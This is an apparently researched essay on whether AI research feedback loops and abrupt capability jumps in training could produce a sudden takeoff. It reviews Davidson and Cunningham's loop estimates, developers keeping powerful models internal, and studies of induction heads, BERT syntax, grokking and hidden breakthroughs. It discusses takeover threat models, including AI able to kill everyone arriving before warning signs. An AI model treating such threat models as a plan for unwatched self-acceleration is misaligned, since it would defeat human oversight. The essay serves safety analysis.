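Suppose a company's researchers would take 12 months to double software efficiency without AI. The company's current model makes research 1.2 times as fast, so the doubling takes ten months. A training run then produces a model that makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, so the same doubling takes six months.

On a graph of software efficiency with a logarithmic vertical axis, the line becomes steeper when the staff start using the new model. The slope is the same whether the model acquired its research skills in one day of training or gradually over three months.

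Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how much each further improvement in software speeds up research. With Davidson's value of 1.25 for *r*, and with staff and chips fixed, each doubling takes about 1.74 times as much research as the one before (2 to the power of 1/1.25). The table shows how long successive doublings take, assuming research speed changes only when a doubling is complete.

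| Effect of each software doubling on research speed | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 6 months | 10.4 months | 18.2 months |
| 1.25 times as fast | 6 months | 8.4 months | 11.6 months |
| 1.74 times as fast | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 5.2 months | 4.5 months |

Progress accelerates only if each doubling makes research more than 1.74 times as fast. The new model gives the same initial boost in every row, so the size of that boost does not show which row the company is in. If later improvements don't make research faster, the increasing difficulty of research outweighs the boost by the second doubling, which takes longer than the ten months a doubling took before the new model.

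Companies also hire people and buy chips, which can keep progress steady or speed it up even if AI contributes nothing, so a faster succession of models doesn't by itself show that AI is causing the acceleration.

### How strong the loop is so far

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the factors in their condition from public data. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have each been tripling every year, which makes the return to research equal to 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Judging by past models, one more point on this index requires about 15 per cent more effective compute. If that increase comes from better software and the return to research is 1, reaching the next point as quickly as the last takes about 15 per cent more research effort. The loop is therefore self-sustaining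 if each point raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

They then estimate how much it has actually risen. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent per point. Reaching 15 per cent per point would have required more than a ninefold gain. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

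The 9 per cent is probably too high. The authors think the staff very likely overestimated their gains, and the staff were surveyed about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Technical workers surveyed by the evaluation group METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4 per cent per point. Research also depends on experiments, so making staff more productive raises total research output by less. According to one estimate, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs.

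The 15 per cent threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that software efficiency, counting every stage of training, grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. If so, and if the other inputs stayed the same, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 per cent, so the estimated 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort has probably also grown faster than they assume, which would lower the return and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The result is therefore too sensitive to its inputs to rule out self-sustaining acceleration.

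An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude models from 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

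In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. Twofold acceleration is a different test from the feedback condition. A company could reach twice its unaided pace and stay there without meeting the condition, as in the third row of the table, or it could meet the condition while its pace was still less than double.

Even a strong acceleration may be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will help more with some parts of training than with others. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost 50 units each, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's cost to 5 units reduces the total from 100 to 55. Even cutting it to zero would leave 50, so training could become at most twice as efficient. Progress would be fast at first and then stall until AI could improve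 the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI progress is more likely to accelerate first in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, than in economically useful work generally.

### A sudden change in research ability

Defenders of the single-run view can also use the research loop to reply to Christiano. Suppose AI can do nearly everything in AI research except judge which experiments are worth running. People must still make those decisions, which limits the benefit of running more copies. If a training run suddenly produced that judgement, the limit would disappear, and research output could grow in step with software efficiency. In the example above, the company would move from the second row of the table to the fourth with a single new model. Weaker systems would have come first, as Christiano expects, but their effect would have been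 much smaller.

A transition can do this only if it changes how strongly research responds to later improvements. A one-time boost, however large, only makes the slope steeper for a while. Models must also gain research judgement all at once, since a gradual gain over several models would fit Davidson's picture of partial automation better. None of these writers has evidence that a training run has suddenly produced such an ability.

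The acceleration would also take time after the transition. Eth and Davidson discuss two obstacles, a limited supply of chips for experiments and the months it takes to train each new generation. They think companies could plausibly work around both, for instance by using more efficient algorithms to shorten training runs. Some improvements, such as better tools for an existing model, require no long run. Still, they describe dramatic progress within months, while a transition inside a run might last days. Much of this progress would come from a series of improved systems, as in the feedback loops that Pope considered possible. They stress that their analysis does not depend on a sudden jump in capability.

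But the intermediate systems might stay inside the company. Christiano expects people to see weaker AI at work in the economy before very powerful AI arrives, but a developer could use each new model for its own research and release none of them. Davidson expects shorter delays for AI used in research than for products, because there are fewer regulations and no customers to win over. He thinks it plausible that AI able to kill everyone could arrive before AI actually adds 10 trillion dollars a year to world output. Developers would still build a sequence of increasingly capable models, but the large economic effects that Christiano expects would come too late to serve as a warning. Eth and Davidson therefore call for evaluations of the most powerful systems that companies use internally.

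Companies have a financial reason to release their models. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second feedback loop, in which better AI brings in revenue, the revenue pays for chips and data, and these produce better AI. A company that keeps its models to itself gives up that revenue. But they also note that AI companies pay for most of their spending with outside investment, so a company with patient investors could keep several generations of models to itself.

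## How sudden the changes inside a run are

The argument that a single training run could produce a sudden takeoff starts from the premise that abilities can form abruptly during training. Researchers have studied how long three such changes lasted and what happened inside the network during each: the formation of induction heads, the appearance of grammatical structure in the language model BERT, and grokking. Induction heads and grammatical structure form quickly, and the behaviour that depends on them changes at about the same time. In grokking, the internal structure can grow for thousands of steps before the test score improves.

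### Induction heads

Language models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head computes a query for the current token and a key for every token so far. The more closely a token's key matches the query, the more information the head takes from that token.

An induction head works together with a head in an earlier layer. Suppose a novel mentions "Mrs Dursley", and a few lines later the model reaches "Mrs" again. The earlier head, called a previous-token head, has already marked each token with the one before it, so "Dursley" is marked as following "Mrs". The induction head looks for a token that followed "Mrs", finds "Dursley", and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. The same two steps work for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence, so the circuit does not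 depend on memorised phrases.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed the training of 34 transformers of different sizes. They wanted to know how these circuits relate to in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads further into a text. Their score for it is

*loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token,*

averaged over many texts. Context lowers the loss, so the score is negative, and its size shows how much the extra 450 tokens help.

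In models with more than one layer, the loss at position 500 was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) below the loss at position 50 until the models had been trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens the gap had grown to about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. The models therefore at first gave the correct token less than about 1.16 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, and later about 1.5 times as much. The final gap was about the same for small and large models.

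Induction heads formed in the same window. To identify them, the researchers gave each model random sequences that repeat and checked which heads attended to the token that had come next the first time. The training loss also has a small bump in this window, the only one in the run. The loss averages over every kind of text, so a new skill such as arithmetic would barely change it. A visible bump therefore implies that the model's predictions changed across many kinds of text.

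Some of those predictions improved and others got worse. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because the two earlier uses of "Mrs" were both followed by "Dursley". An induction head would produce both effects.

Olsson and colleagues place the window in which induction heads form perhaps 1 to 2 per cent of the way through training a large model. If 2.5 billion tokens is 1 per cent of the run, the run has 250 billion tokens and the change takes 1 per cent of it, or one day in 100. If the window stayed at the same token counts in a run of 10 trillion tokens, the change would take 0.025 per cent of the run, or 36 minutes in 100 days. The window may not stay there, because *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*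 (2025) reports that induction heads emerge more slowly when the model trains on longer contexts.

### Whether induction heads produce the improvement

Two changes can coincide without either causing the other. Olsson and colleagues checked that no scheduled change in the training settings happened during the transition, and they saw the same transition when they trained some small models on different text. But all their other models read the same tokens in the same order, so the matching curves are less independent than they look.

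They therefore altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In a standard transformer, a token's key in the first layer reflects only that token, so a single head cannot search for a token that followed "Mrs". In the altered version, each head uses

*s × the token's own key + (1 − s) × the previous token's key,*

where training sets a separate *s* between 0 and 1 for each head. One head can now do the work of two. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, which they had barely shown before, and larger models acquired it earlier. The improvement moved with the mechanism, which is hard to explain if the two had merely coincided.

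The researchers also removed individual heads from trained networks and measured how much worse the networks performed. In small models with only attention layers, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads, from the start of the transition to the end of training. In small models that also had layers that process each token separately, as most transformers do, the removals showed that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only suggested that they account for most of the improvement.

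Olsson and colleagues did not run such removals on their largest models, because the computation needed for a full set grows faster than the size of the model. For those models, they relied on matching curves and on examples. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found induction heads that did more than copy. One matched words in a sentence to their translations earlier in the text. Another put about 65 per cent of its attention on the right earlier examples in a test of recognising abstract patterns. They describe their overall evidence for large models as correlational.

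*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports later experiments on somewhat larger models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. With all their induction heads switched off, the two smaller models predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance, and the largest did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. These results show that induction heads contribute causally to in-context learning on an artificial task. Because the models were already trained, the experiments provide no evidence about the timing of the change during training.

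Removing heads one at a time can also wrongly suggest that none of them matters much. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contains two labelled characters and then a third that matches one of them, and the network has to label the third. The labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so the network can't memorise them and must copy from the context. Several heads in the second layer became induction heads. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point because the others made up for it, even though the strongest could reach 98 per cent by itself.

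Olsson and colleagues directly observed the speed of the change in both the induction heads and the in-context learning score. It is uncertain how much of large models' in-context learning comes from induction heads, but this does not affect how fast the change was.

### Grammar in a masked language model

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found another abrupt change large enough to show in the average loss. They trained BERT, a masked language model, by hiding 15 per cent of the tokens in a text and having the model predict them from the words on both sides.

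During training, some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may link "nests" to the adjective "ugly" and another to the verb "builds". Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. They measured it by checking how often the strongest attention links matched the grammatical links in a set of annotated newspaper articles.

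In all three runs, the loss dropped steeply between about step 20,000 and step 30,000. Almost all of the attention structure appeared in a brief window at the start of the drop. It then levelled off while the loss kept falling, and the model began to handle difficult grammar. To test this, they used BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The model succeeds on a pair if it scores the grammatical sentence higher, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The researchers dated the start of each change to the point where its curve bent upwards most sharply.

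The planned run had a million steps, and the analysis covers the first 300,000. The drop takes up 1 per cent of the planned run, or about 3 per cent of the analysed part.

Chen and colleagues still found these transitions with continuous measures, so they are not a product of pass-or-fail scoring. The transitions also appeared when the team plotted results against the overall magnitude of the network's parameters instead of training steps.

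To test whether the grammatical ability depends on the attention structure, they added a term to the loss during training:

*new loss = prediction loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words.*

A positive λ penalises the structure and a negative one rewards it. The table gives the average results after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and the researchers fine-tuned each model on these tasks before testing it.

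| Treatment of the attention structure | Prediction loss | GLUE score | BLiMP score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When Chen and colleagues suppressed the structure throughout training, neither the structure nor the grammatical ability showed a clear onset. They conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar, but their results support a weaker claim, since a model trained without it still scores 17 points above guessing on BLiMP, compared with 24 for an untreated model. They acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the grammar. Rewarding the structure left the grammar score unchanged and gave the worst prediction loss of all.

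When the attention structure was suppressed, the model also learned a competing way of using context to predict words, and its loss began to fall faster at about step 6,000. A difference of a few thousand steps in when the suppression was lifted then decided whether the later transition took place. Lifting it at step 3,000 made the model slightly better than one trained without suppression, although this advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Lifting it while the alternative strategy was forming gave the worst models on every measure. If the suppression lasted until well after that strategy had taken hold, the spike in attention structure never came.

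### Grokking on a linear axis

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the phenomenon in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, with about 400,000 parameters, to fill in missing entries in mathematical tables. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which whole numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. They trained the network on half of the equations and represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the symbols gave no indication that 5 comes after 4.

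The network answered its training equations almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. On equations it had not seen, it improved very little until step 100,000 and was nearly perfect only near step 1,000,000. The published graph has a logarithmic horizontal axis, which gives later steps less space than earlier ones.

| Stage | Steps | Share of a logarithmic axis from step 1 | Share of a linear axis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
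| Fitting the training equations | 1 to 1,000 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Little sign of generalisation | 1,000 to 100,000 | 33% | 9.9% |
| Climb to near-perfect accuracy on new equations | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 17% | 90% |

On a linear axis, the graph would show a short flat stretch and then a climb across the rest of its width. These figures mark only the beginning and end of the climb, so part of it could be steeper. But generalisation in this run is unusually late, not especially quick.

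The delay also depends heavily on the training set-up and the amount of data. For this graph, Power and colleagues left out weight decay, which continually shrinks the network's parameters, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. In their other experiments, weight decay more than halved the number of examples the network needed to generalise, compared with most alternatives. For one operation, when the network trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing a further 1 per cent lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50 per cent. With larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose at closer to the same time.

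In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on tasks with images, language and molecules, where it does not normally appear, and eliminated it on mathematical tables. They did this by controlling the size of the parameters at the start of training, as Barez and colleagues explain. Grokking can therefore occur outside arithmetic, but researchers had to arrange special conditions to see it there.

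### The circuit behind the jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network does internally. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The run lasted 40,000 epochs, or complete passes through the training data. Each epoch was a single step that used all the training pairs at once.

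The network had learned to add by rotation. If each number is an angle, turning a clock hand by the first angle and then by the second gives the angle of the sum, and a full turn takes care of the wrapping. The calculation has three steps:

1. The network converts each input number *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number that sets how far the hand turns for each unit.
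2. It combines the two inputs using the standard identity cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and the matching identity for the sine.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

A single value of *k* separates the answers poorly. With *k* = 1, an answer off by one scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. The network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which the researchers call key frequencies, and added up the results. With equal weights, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

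To check this account, the researchers removed frequencies from the network's output. The loss rose substantially when they removed any one of the five frequencies, and fell by 70 per cent when they removed everything except those five. Networks that started from other random parameters used different frequencies but the same method.

Knowing the finished algorithm, they could return to earlier checkpoints and ask how much of it was already in place. They defined two progress measures for this:

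- Restricted loss is the loss when the researchers keep only the key frequencies (and a constant) in the output. It falls as the rotation circuit becomes able to give correct answers by itself.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when they remove the key frequencies and keep everything else. Memorised answers are spread across all frequencies, so this loss stays low while the network relies on memory and rises as it comes to rely on the circuit.

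These measures divide the run into three phases, followed by a stable period.

| Phase | Epochs | Share of the run | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | 3.5% | Training loss and excluded loss fall, while test loss and restricted loss stay high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | 20% | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, while training and test loss stay flat |
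| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | 11.5% | Test loss drops suddenly and restricted loss keeps falling |
| Stable period | 14,000 to 40,000 | 65% | Test performance stays near perfect |

The circuit therefore forms over 8,000 epochs with no sign of it in ordinary test results. Those results stay poor because the memorising components are still active and interfere with the circuit on unseen pairs. Suppose the circuit gives the correct answer a lead of 3 points, but leftover memorisation adds a random amount between −10 and 10 to the score of each of the 113 candidates. One of the 112 wrong answers will usually score highest. If weight decay shrinks the random amounts to between −1 and 1, the correct answer always wins, although the circuit is no stronger. When the researchers filtered out everything except the key frequencies in the actual network, the filtered output became accurate on new pairs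 before the unfiltered output did.

Weight decay seems to drive both the slow phase and the sudden one, since the circuit fits the training pairs with smaller parameters than memorisation does. Barez and colleagues describe later research that treats grokking as a competition between the circuit and memorisation. Researchers used this account to correctly predict two further effects. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalised loses the ability when it continues training on too little data. In "semi-grokking", delayed generalisation stops short of perfect accuracy.

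Neither progress measure was available while the network was training. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that checks all 56 possible frequencies and takes the largest effect. Researchers could apply it without knowing which frequencies the network will use, but they would still need to know that the network will add by rotation.

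Nanda and colleagues also separated the delay in grokking from its abruptness. When their network trained on at least 60 per cent of the pairs, it generalised straight away. When they trained transformers on a constant supply of new problems in five-digit addition, there was no gap between training and test loss, because the networks almost never saw the same problem twice. But the loss still fell in several abrupt drops, as the network learned to produce one digit of the answer after another. The long delay comes from limited data and regularisation, while abrupt drops can occur without either. (Nanda has also conjectured that the smooth loss curve of a large model is the sum of many such drops.)

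### Why the change speeds up once it starts

Nanda and colleagues suggest that abrupt changes happen because the parts of a circuit depend on each other, though they label this as speculation. An induction head needs a previous-token head to record which token came before each one, and in some tasks that record is useful only if an induction head reads it. While both heads are weak, improving either one hardly lowers the loss, so gradient descent changes them very little. As one improves, improving the other lowers the loss more, so each speeds up the other's improvement.

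A simple calculation shows how this can produce a long wait and a short climb. Give each part of a circuit a strength between 0 and 1, and let the strength of the whole circuit be the product of its parts. Let the loss be half the square of the gap between the circuit's strength and 1. Gradient descent then strengthens each part at a rate equal to

*(product of the other parts' strengths) × (1 − strength of the circuit).*

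If every part starts at 0.01, the times, in arbitrary units, are as follows.

| Number of parts | Time until the circuit reaches 0.1 | Time from 0.1 to 0.9 | Climb as a share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 0.1 | 2.2 | 96% |
| Two | 3.5 | 2.2 | 39% |
| Three | 98 | 2.0 | 2% |

The climb takes about the same time in every row, but the wait before it gets much longer as parts are added. At the start, each part of a two-part circuit changes 100 times more slowly than it would alone, and each part of a three-part circuit changes 10,000 times more slowly. Halfway through the wait, each part of the three-part circuit has reached a strength of only 0.02, so even someone who measured the parts directly would see little until late.

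The calculation assumes that every part starts with some strength. If all of them started at zero, none would ever improve, so gradient descent in a real network also needs something to build on. Nanda and colleagues think it most likely that rough versions of the parts exist from the start by luck. For example, a head that attends equally to all earlier tokens also picks up a little information about the previous one, which a rough induction head could use. Another possibility is that each part is useful before the next one develops, as a light-sensitive membrane was useful before the eye had a lens. They rule this out as a full explanation because a transformer also learns to continue repeated sequences in otherwise random text, where the previous token by itself doesn't help predict the next one. The addition network also didn't find its solution by chance, since the progress measures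 show it improving steadily beforehand.

Singh and colleagues tested the idea of interacting parts by intervening during training. Their character-labelling network at first learned only that the answer was one of the two labels it was shown, which gave 50 per cent accuracy. Accuracy stayed there for a while, then jumped to 99.99 per cent. The researchers repeated the training with chosen internal signals held fixed so they could watch the remaining parts develop separately. They identified three smaller circuits that each developed smoothly, and they think the interaction between them may cause the abrupt change. One of the circuits copies the correct label to the output, a step that earlier researchers had often assumed was easy.

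Gautam Reddy had earlier reached a similar explanation with a much simpler model. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, it describes an induction head with only three parameters. Each step takes the result of another as its input, and the network learns the steps in sequence. Learning one step makes the next worth learning, so progress is slow at first and rapid at the end. Singh and colleagues note that Reddy's measurements on actual networks track which signals rise together, whereas holding a signal fixed can show which ones the change depends on. On both accounts, a chain of steps can produce an abrupt change in behaviour even when no single step is abrupt.

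### How much of a run each change takes

Whether the internal structure changes suddenly depends partly on how finely researchers measure it. Whole heads start behaving like induction heads within the same narrow window in which the model's behaviour changes. BERT's attention structure, also measured at the level of whole heads, appears just as abruptly. But Singh and colleagues found that the parts of an induction circuit develop smoothly, and Nanda and colleagues found the same for the frequencies in the addition network.

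The share of a run that a change takes up is an awkward measure of its speed, because it depends on when the developer stops training. The cleanup phase in the addition network took up 11.5 per cent of a 40,000-epoch run, but it would have taken up 33 per cent if the researchers had stopped as soon as it ended. Comparing the length of the change with the amount of training before it avoids this problem.

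| Change | Training before it | Length of the change | Length relative to the training before it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induction heads and in-context learning | 2.5 billion tokens | 2.5 billion tokens | 1 |
| Attention structure and grammar in BERT | 20,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 0.5 |
| Addition modulo 113: circuit formation | 1,400 epochs | 8,000 epochs | 5.7 |
| Addition modulo 113: drop in test loss | 9,400 epochs | 4,600 epochs | 0.5 |
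| Division modulo 97: accuracy on new equations | 100,000 steps | 900,000 steps | 9 |

Each of these changes took at least about half as long as all the training before it. Similarly, Nanda and colleagues cite research that found AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts between steps 10,000 and 30,000, so that change took twice as long as the training before it. Induction heads form in such a small part of a large model's run mainly because they form so early.

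At the same relative pace, an ability that first appeared late in a run would take much longer to develop in calendar time. A change that began on day 60 of a 100-day run would take 30 days if it lasted half as long as the training before it. But the mechanism doesn't guarantee this pace. In the calculation with three parts, the climb takes only about 2 per cent as long as the wait. At that ratio, a change that began on day 60 would be over in about 30 hours.

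## Whether sudden changes average out in large models

The loss of a large language model falls smoothly throughout pretraining, apart from the early bump that accompanies induction heads. Large models may learn most things gradually, or they may learn many things suddenly but at different times, so that averaging the loss over all the training text smooths out the steps. If the second explanation is right, a dangerous ability could form abruptly while the developer's overall loss curve looked normal.

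### A smooth curve made of small steps

Nanda and Lieberum (2022) proposed the second explanation, which they label as speculation, in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. If a network consists largely of separate circuits, and each forms abruptly, then circuits that differ in complexity and usefulness will form at different points in training. The fall in total loss would then be the sum of many small drops.

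Their evidence comes from small transformers trained on artificial tasks. In five-digit addition, the loss on each digit drops separately, and there are few enough drops that the total loss curve has visible bumps. Addition of 15-digit numbers produces 16 drops. In another task, the network reads a list with exactly one number of 10 or more and has to repeat that number at the end. It learns ten rules, one for each possible number, and each rule has its own transition. The rules are equally difficult, so their transitions nearly coincide, and the total curve is less bumpy than the one for addition.

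A language model's curve would look smooth only if the model had far more than 16 skills and no single skill dominated the total for long. Whether that holds depends on how often the model uses each skill.

### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned the idea into a mathematical model. It has three assumptions. Knowledge and skills come in indivisible units, which they call quanta, and a network has either learned a unit or not. Networks learn the most useful units first. The frequency with which text calls for each unit follows a power law, so that the *k*th most common skill is needed on a share of tokens equal to

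*p*(*k*) = 1 / (*Z* × *k*^(1 + α)),

where α is a positive number and *Z* makes the shares add up to 1. In the simplest version, each token depends on one skill, and every skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies. The loss that remains above the lowest achievable level is then proportional to the total frequency of the skills the network still lacks. For a network that has learned the first *n* skills, this gives approximately

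*loss − lowest achievable loss = constant × 1 / n^α.*

This is a power law, like the ones researchers find when they plot loss against model size. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, a model ten times as large holds ten times as many skills, and loss follows the same power law in the number of parameters. The theoretical model can also describe a single training run. If the number of steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the network learns common skills before rare ones.

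Suppose α is 0.5, so that frequency is proportional to *k* to the power −1.5. The first skill then accounts for 38 per cent of the loss that learning can remove, and the hundredth for 0.04 per cent. The transitions measured in small networks and in BERT lasted at least about half as long as the training before them. The table's last column shows how many other skills start to form while a given skill is still forming, if each transition lasts exactly half as long as the training before it.

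| Skill | Share of removable loss | Removable loss left afterwards | Training time before it (first skill = 1) | Others starting during its transition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 38% | 62% | 1 | 0 |
| 10th | 1.2% | 24% | 32 | 3 |
| 100th | 0.04% | 7.6% | 1,000 | 31 |
| 1,000th | 0.001% | 2.4% | 32,000 | 310 |

Late transitions can't be seen in the loss curve because each is tiny and overlaps with many others. An early transition is large and overlaps with almost no others. This fits the observation that the early induction-head bump is the only one Olsson and colleagues could see.

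The case with α = 0.5 is steeper than real language data seem to be. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models, a family of openly available language models of different sizes, and found α to be about 0.083. With that value, even the first skill accounts for about 8 per cent of the removable loss, and halving what remains of it takes about 4,200 times as many skills.

### How well the quantization model fits

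Michaud and colleagues first built a task that satisfies their assumptions. It has 500 subtasks, and in each one the network must determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 is odd or even. A label identifies the subtask, and the frequencies of the subtasks follow a power law. During training, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the average loss fell smoothly. Sudden learning can therefore produce a smooth power law, at least when the data are designed to satisfy those assumptions.

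The results were less clear for real language. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens of text. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. The researchers explain this with a distinction from genetics between monogenic traits, which depend on one gene, and polygenic traits, which depend on many. A prediction may likewise depend on one skill or on many. If most predictions are polygenic, most will improve gradually even when each underlying skill is learned all at once.

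That explanation lets the hypothesis fit gradual curves, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to test, since a gradual curve could reflect many discrete skills or one continuous process. Michaud and colleagues say that universal discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption, and accept that a smooth process might explain the data more simply. They also warn that some of the sharp drops could be noise, because they had only one model of each size. Their comparison is between finished models, so it cannot show when a change happened within any one training run.

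They then tried to count skills directly. Two predictions probably use the same part of a network if they would push its parameters in similar directions during training. The researchers grouped 10,000 predictions of the smallest Pythia model this way and found many coherent groups, including one for continuing a numerical sequence. If group sizes reflect how often each skill is used, they should fall off with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, give or take at least 0.2. This is compatible with the theory, but the measurement is so imprecise that it would also be compatible with many others.

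Other researchers have kept the idea of discrete skills but changed other parts of the model. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. It proposes a "domino" model, in which a network starts on one skill when it finishes another. In an experiment with two tasks, one ten times rarer than the other, the rarer task took far less than ten times as long because it progressed quickly once the network had learned the common one. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the quantization model to training runs with limited text. Repeating text supplies no new rare skills, so a larger network gains less from its extra capacity when fresh text is limited.

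The domino model would weaken one of the two reasons for a smooth loss curve. If skills form strictly one after another, their transitions do not overlap, so the curve looks smooth only because each transition is small.

### Looking for transitions beneath the loss

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, searched for hidden transitions without deciding in advance which skills to look for. Their method, called POLCA, divides up the loss in two ways. It follows each prediction separately instead of averaging over all of them. It also divides each training step into movements along different directions in the space of parameters, and works out how much each movement changed the loss:

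*change in loss due to one direction ≈ slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved + a correction for curvature.*

Adding up these changes over training gives a curve for each pair of prediction and direction. The researchers chose directions in which the loss has the highest curvature and grouped predictions whose curves had similar shapes. Predictions in the same group may rely on the same skill.

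They tested the method on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. To produce a digit of the answer, the network sometimes has to carry a 1 from the previous column. When they grouped predictions by their ordinary loss curves, they could tell the digit positions apart, but no group consisted mainly of carries.

| Curves used for grouping | Largest share of carries in any group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
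| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss divided among individual parameters | 79% | 1.9% |
| POLCA | 97% | 35.5% |

A breakthrough counts as hidden here if it starts after step 1,000, when the average loss has already levelled off. Its start is defined as the moment when its curve accelerates most, and every curve has such a moment, however slight the acceleration. The 35.5 per cent figure therefore shows only that many groups changed fastest late. The evidence that some of these changes were abrupt comes from the shapes of the curves.

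The team also trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. They kept 26 directions, 22 of which had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Its curve along one direction changed sharply while the ordinary loss on the same words fell smoothly.

Kangaslahti and colleagues take this as support for the conjecture that learning usually consists of many breakthroughs. But the loss on the words in these groups was smooth, so an outsider who tested the model on them would have seen gradual improvement, even though one contribution to it was abrupt. POLCA also drops predictions for which movement along a direction raises the loss. This removed nearly half of the predictions on average in the addition task and more than half in the Wikipedia model, so the remaining curves leave out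 some of the changes that offset the gains.

The method has so far worked only on small models. It needs very frequent checkpoints (every 20 steps in the addition task) and a compute-intensive calculation of curvature, and the researchers say both may be infeasible for large models.

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks that saw each training example once did badly on both old and new examples for a long time. During that time they gradually acquired internal features that did not yet improve their performance, and then they suddenly mastered the whole task. The loss can therefore stay flat while a network changes gradually inside, and it can also be smooth while the network changes abruptly.

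### The same ability at different times

If abilities form abruptly in real language models, separate runs of the same model should show where in training each jump occurs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The ten runs at each size had different random starting parameters, and each run had checkpoints every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000, plus several near the start.

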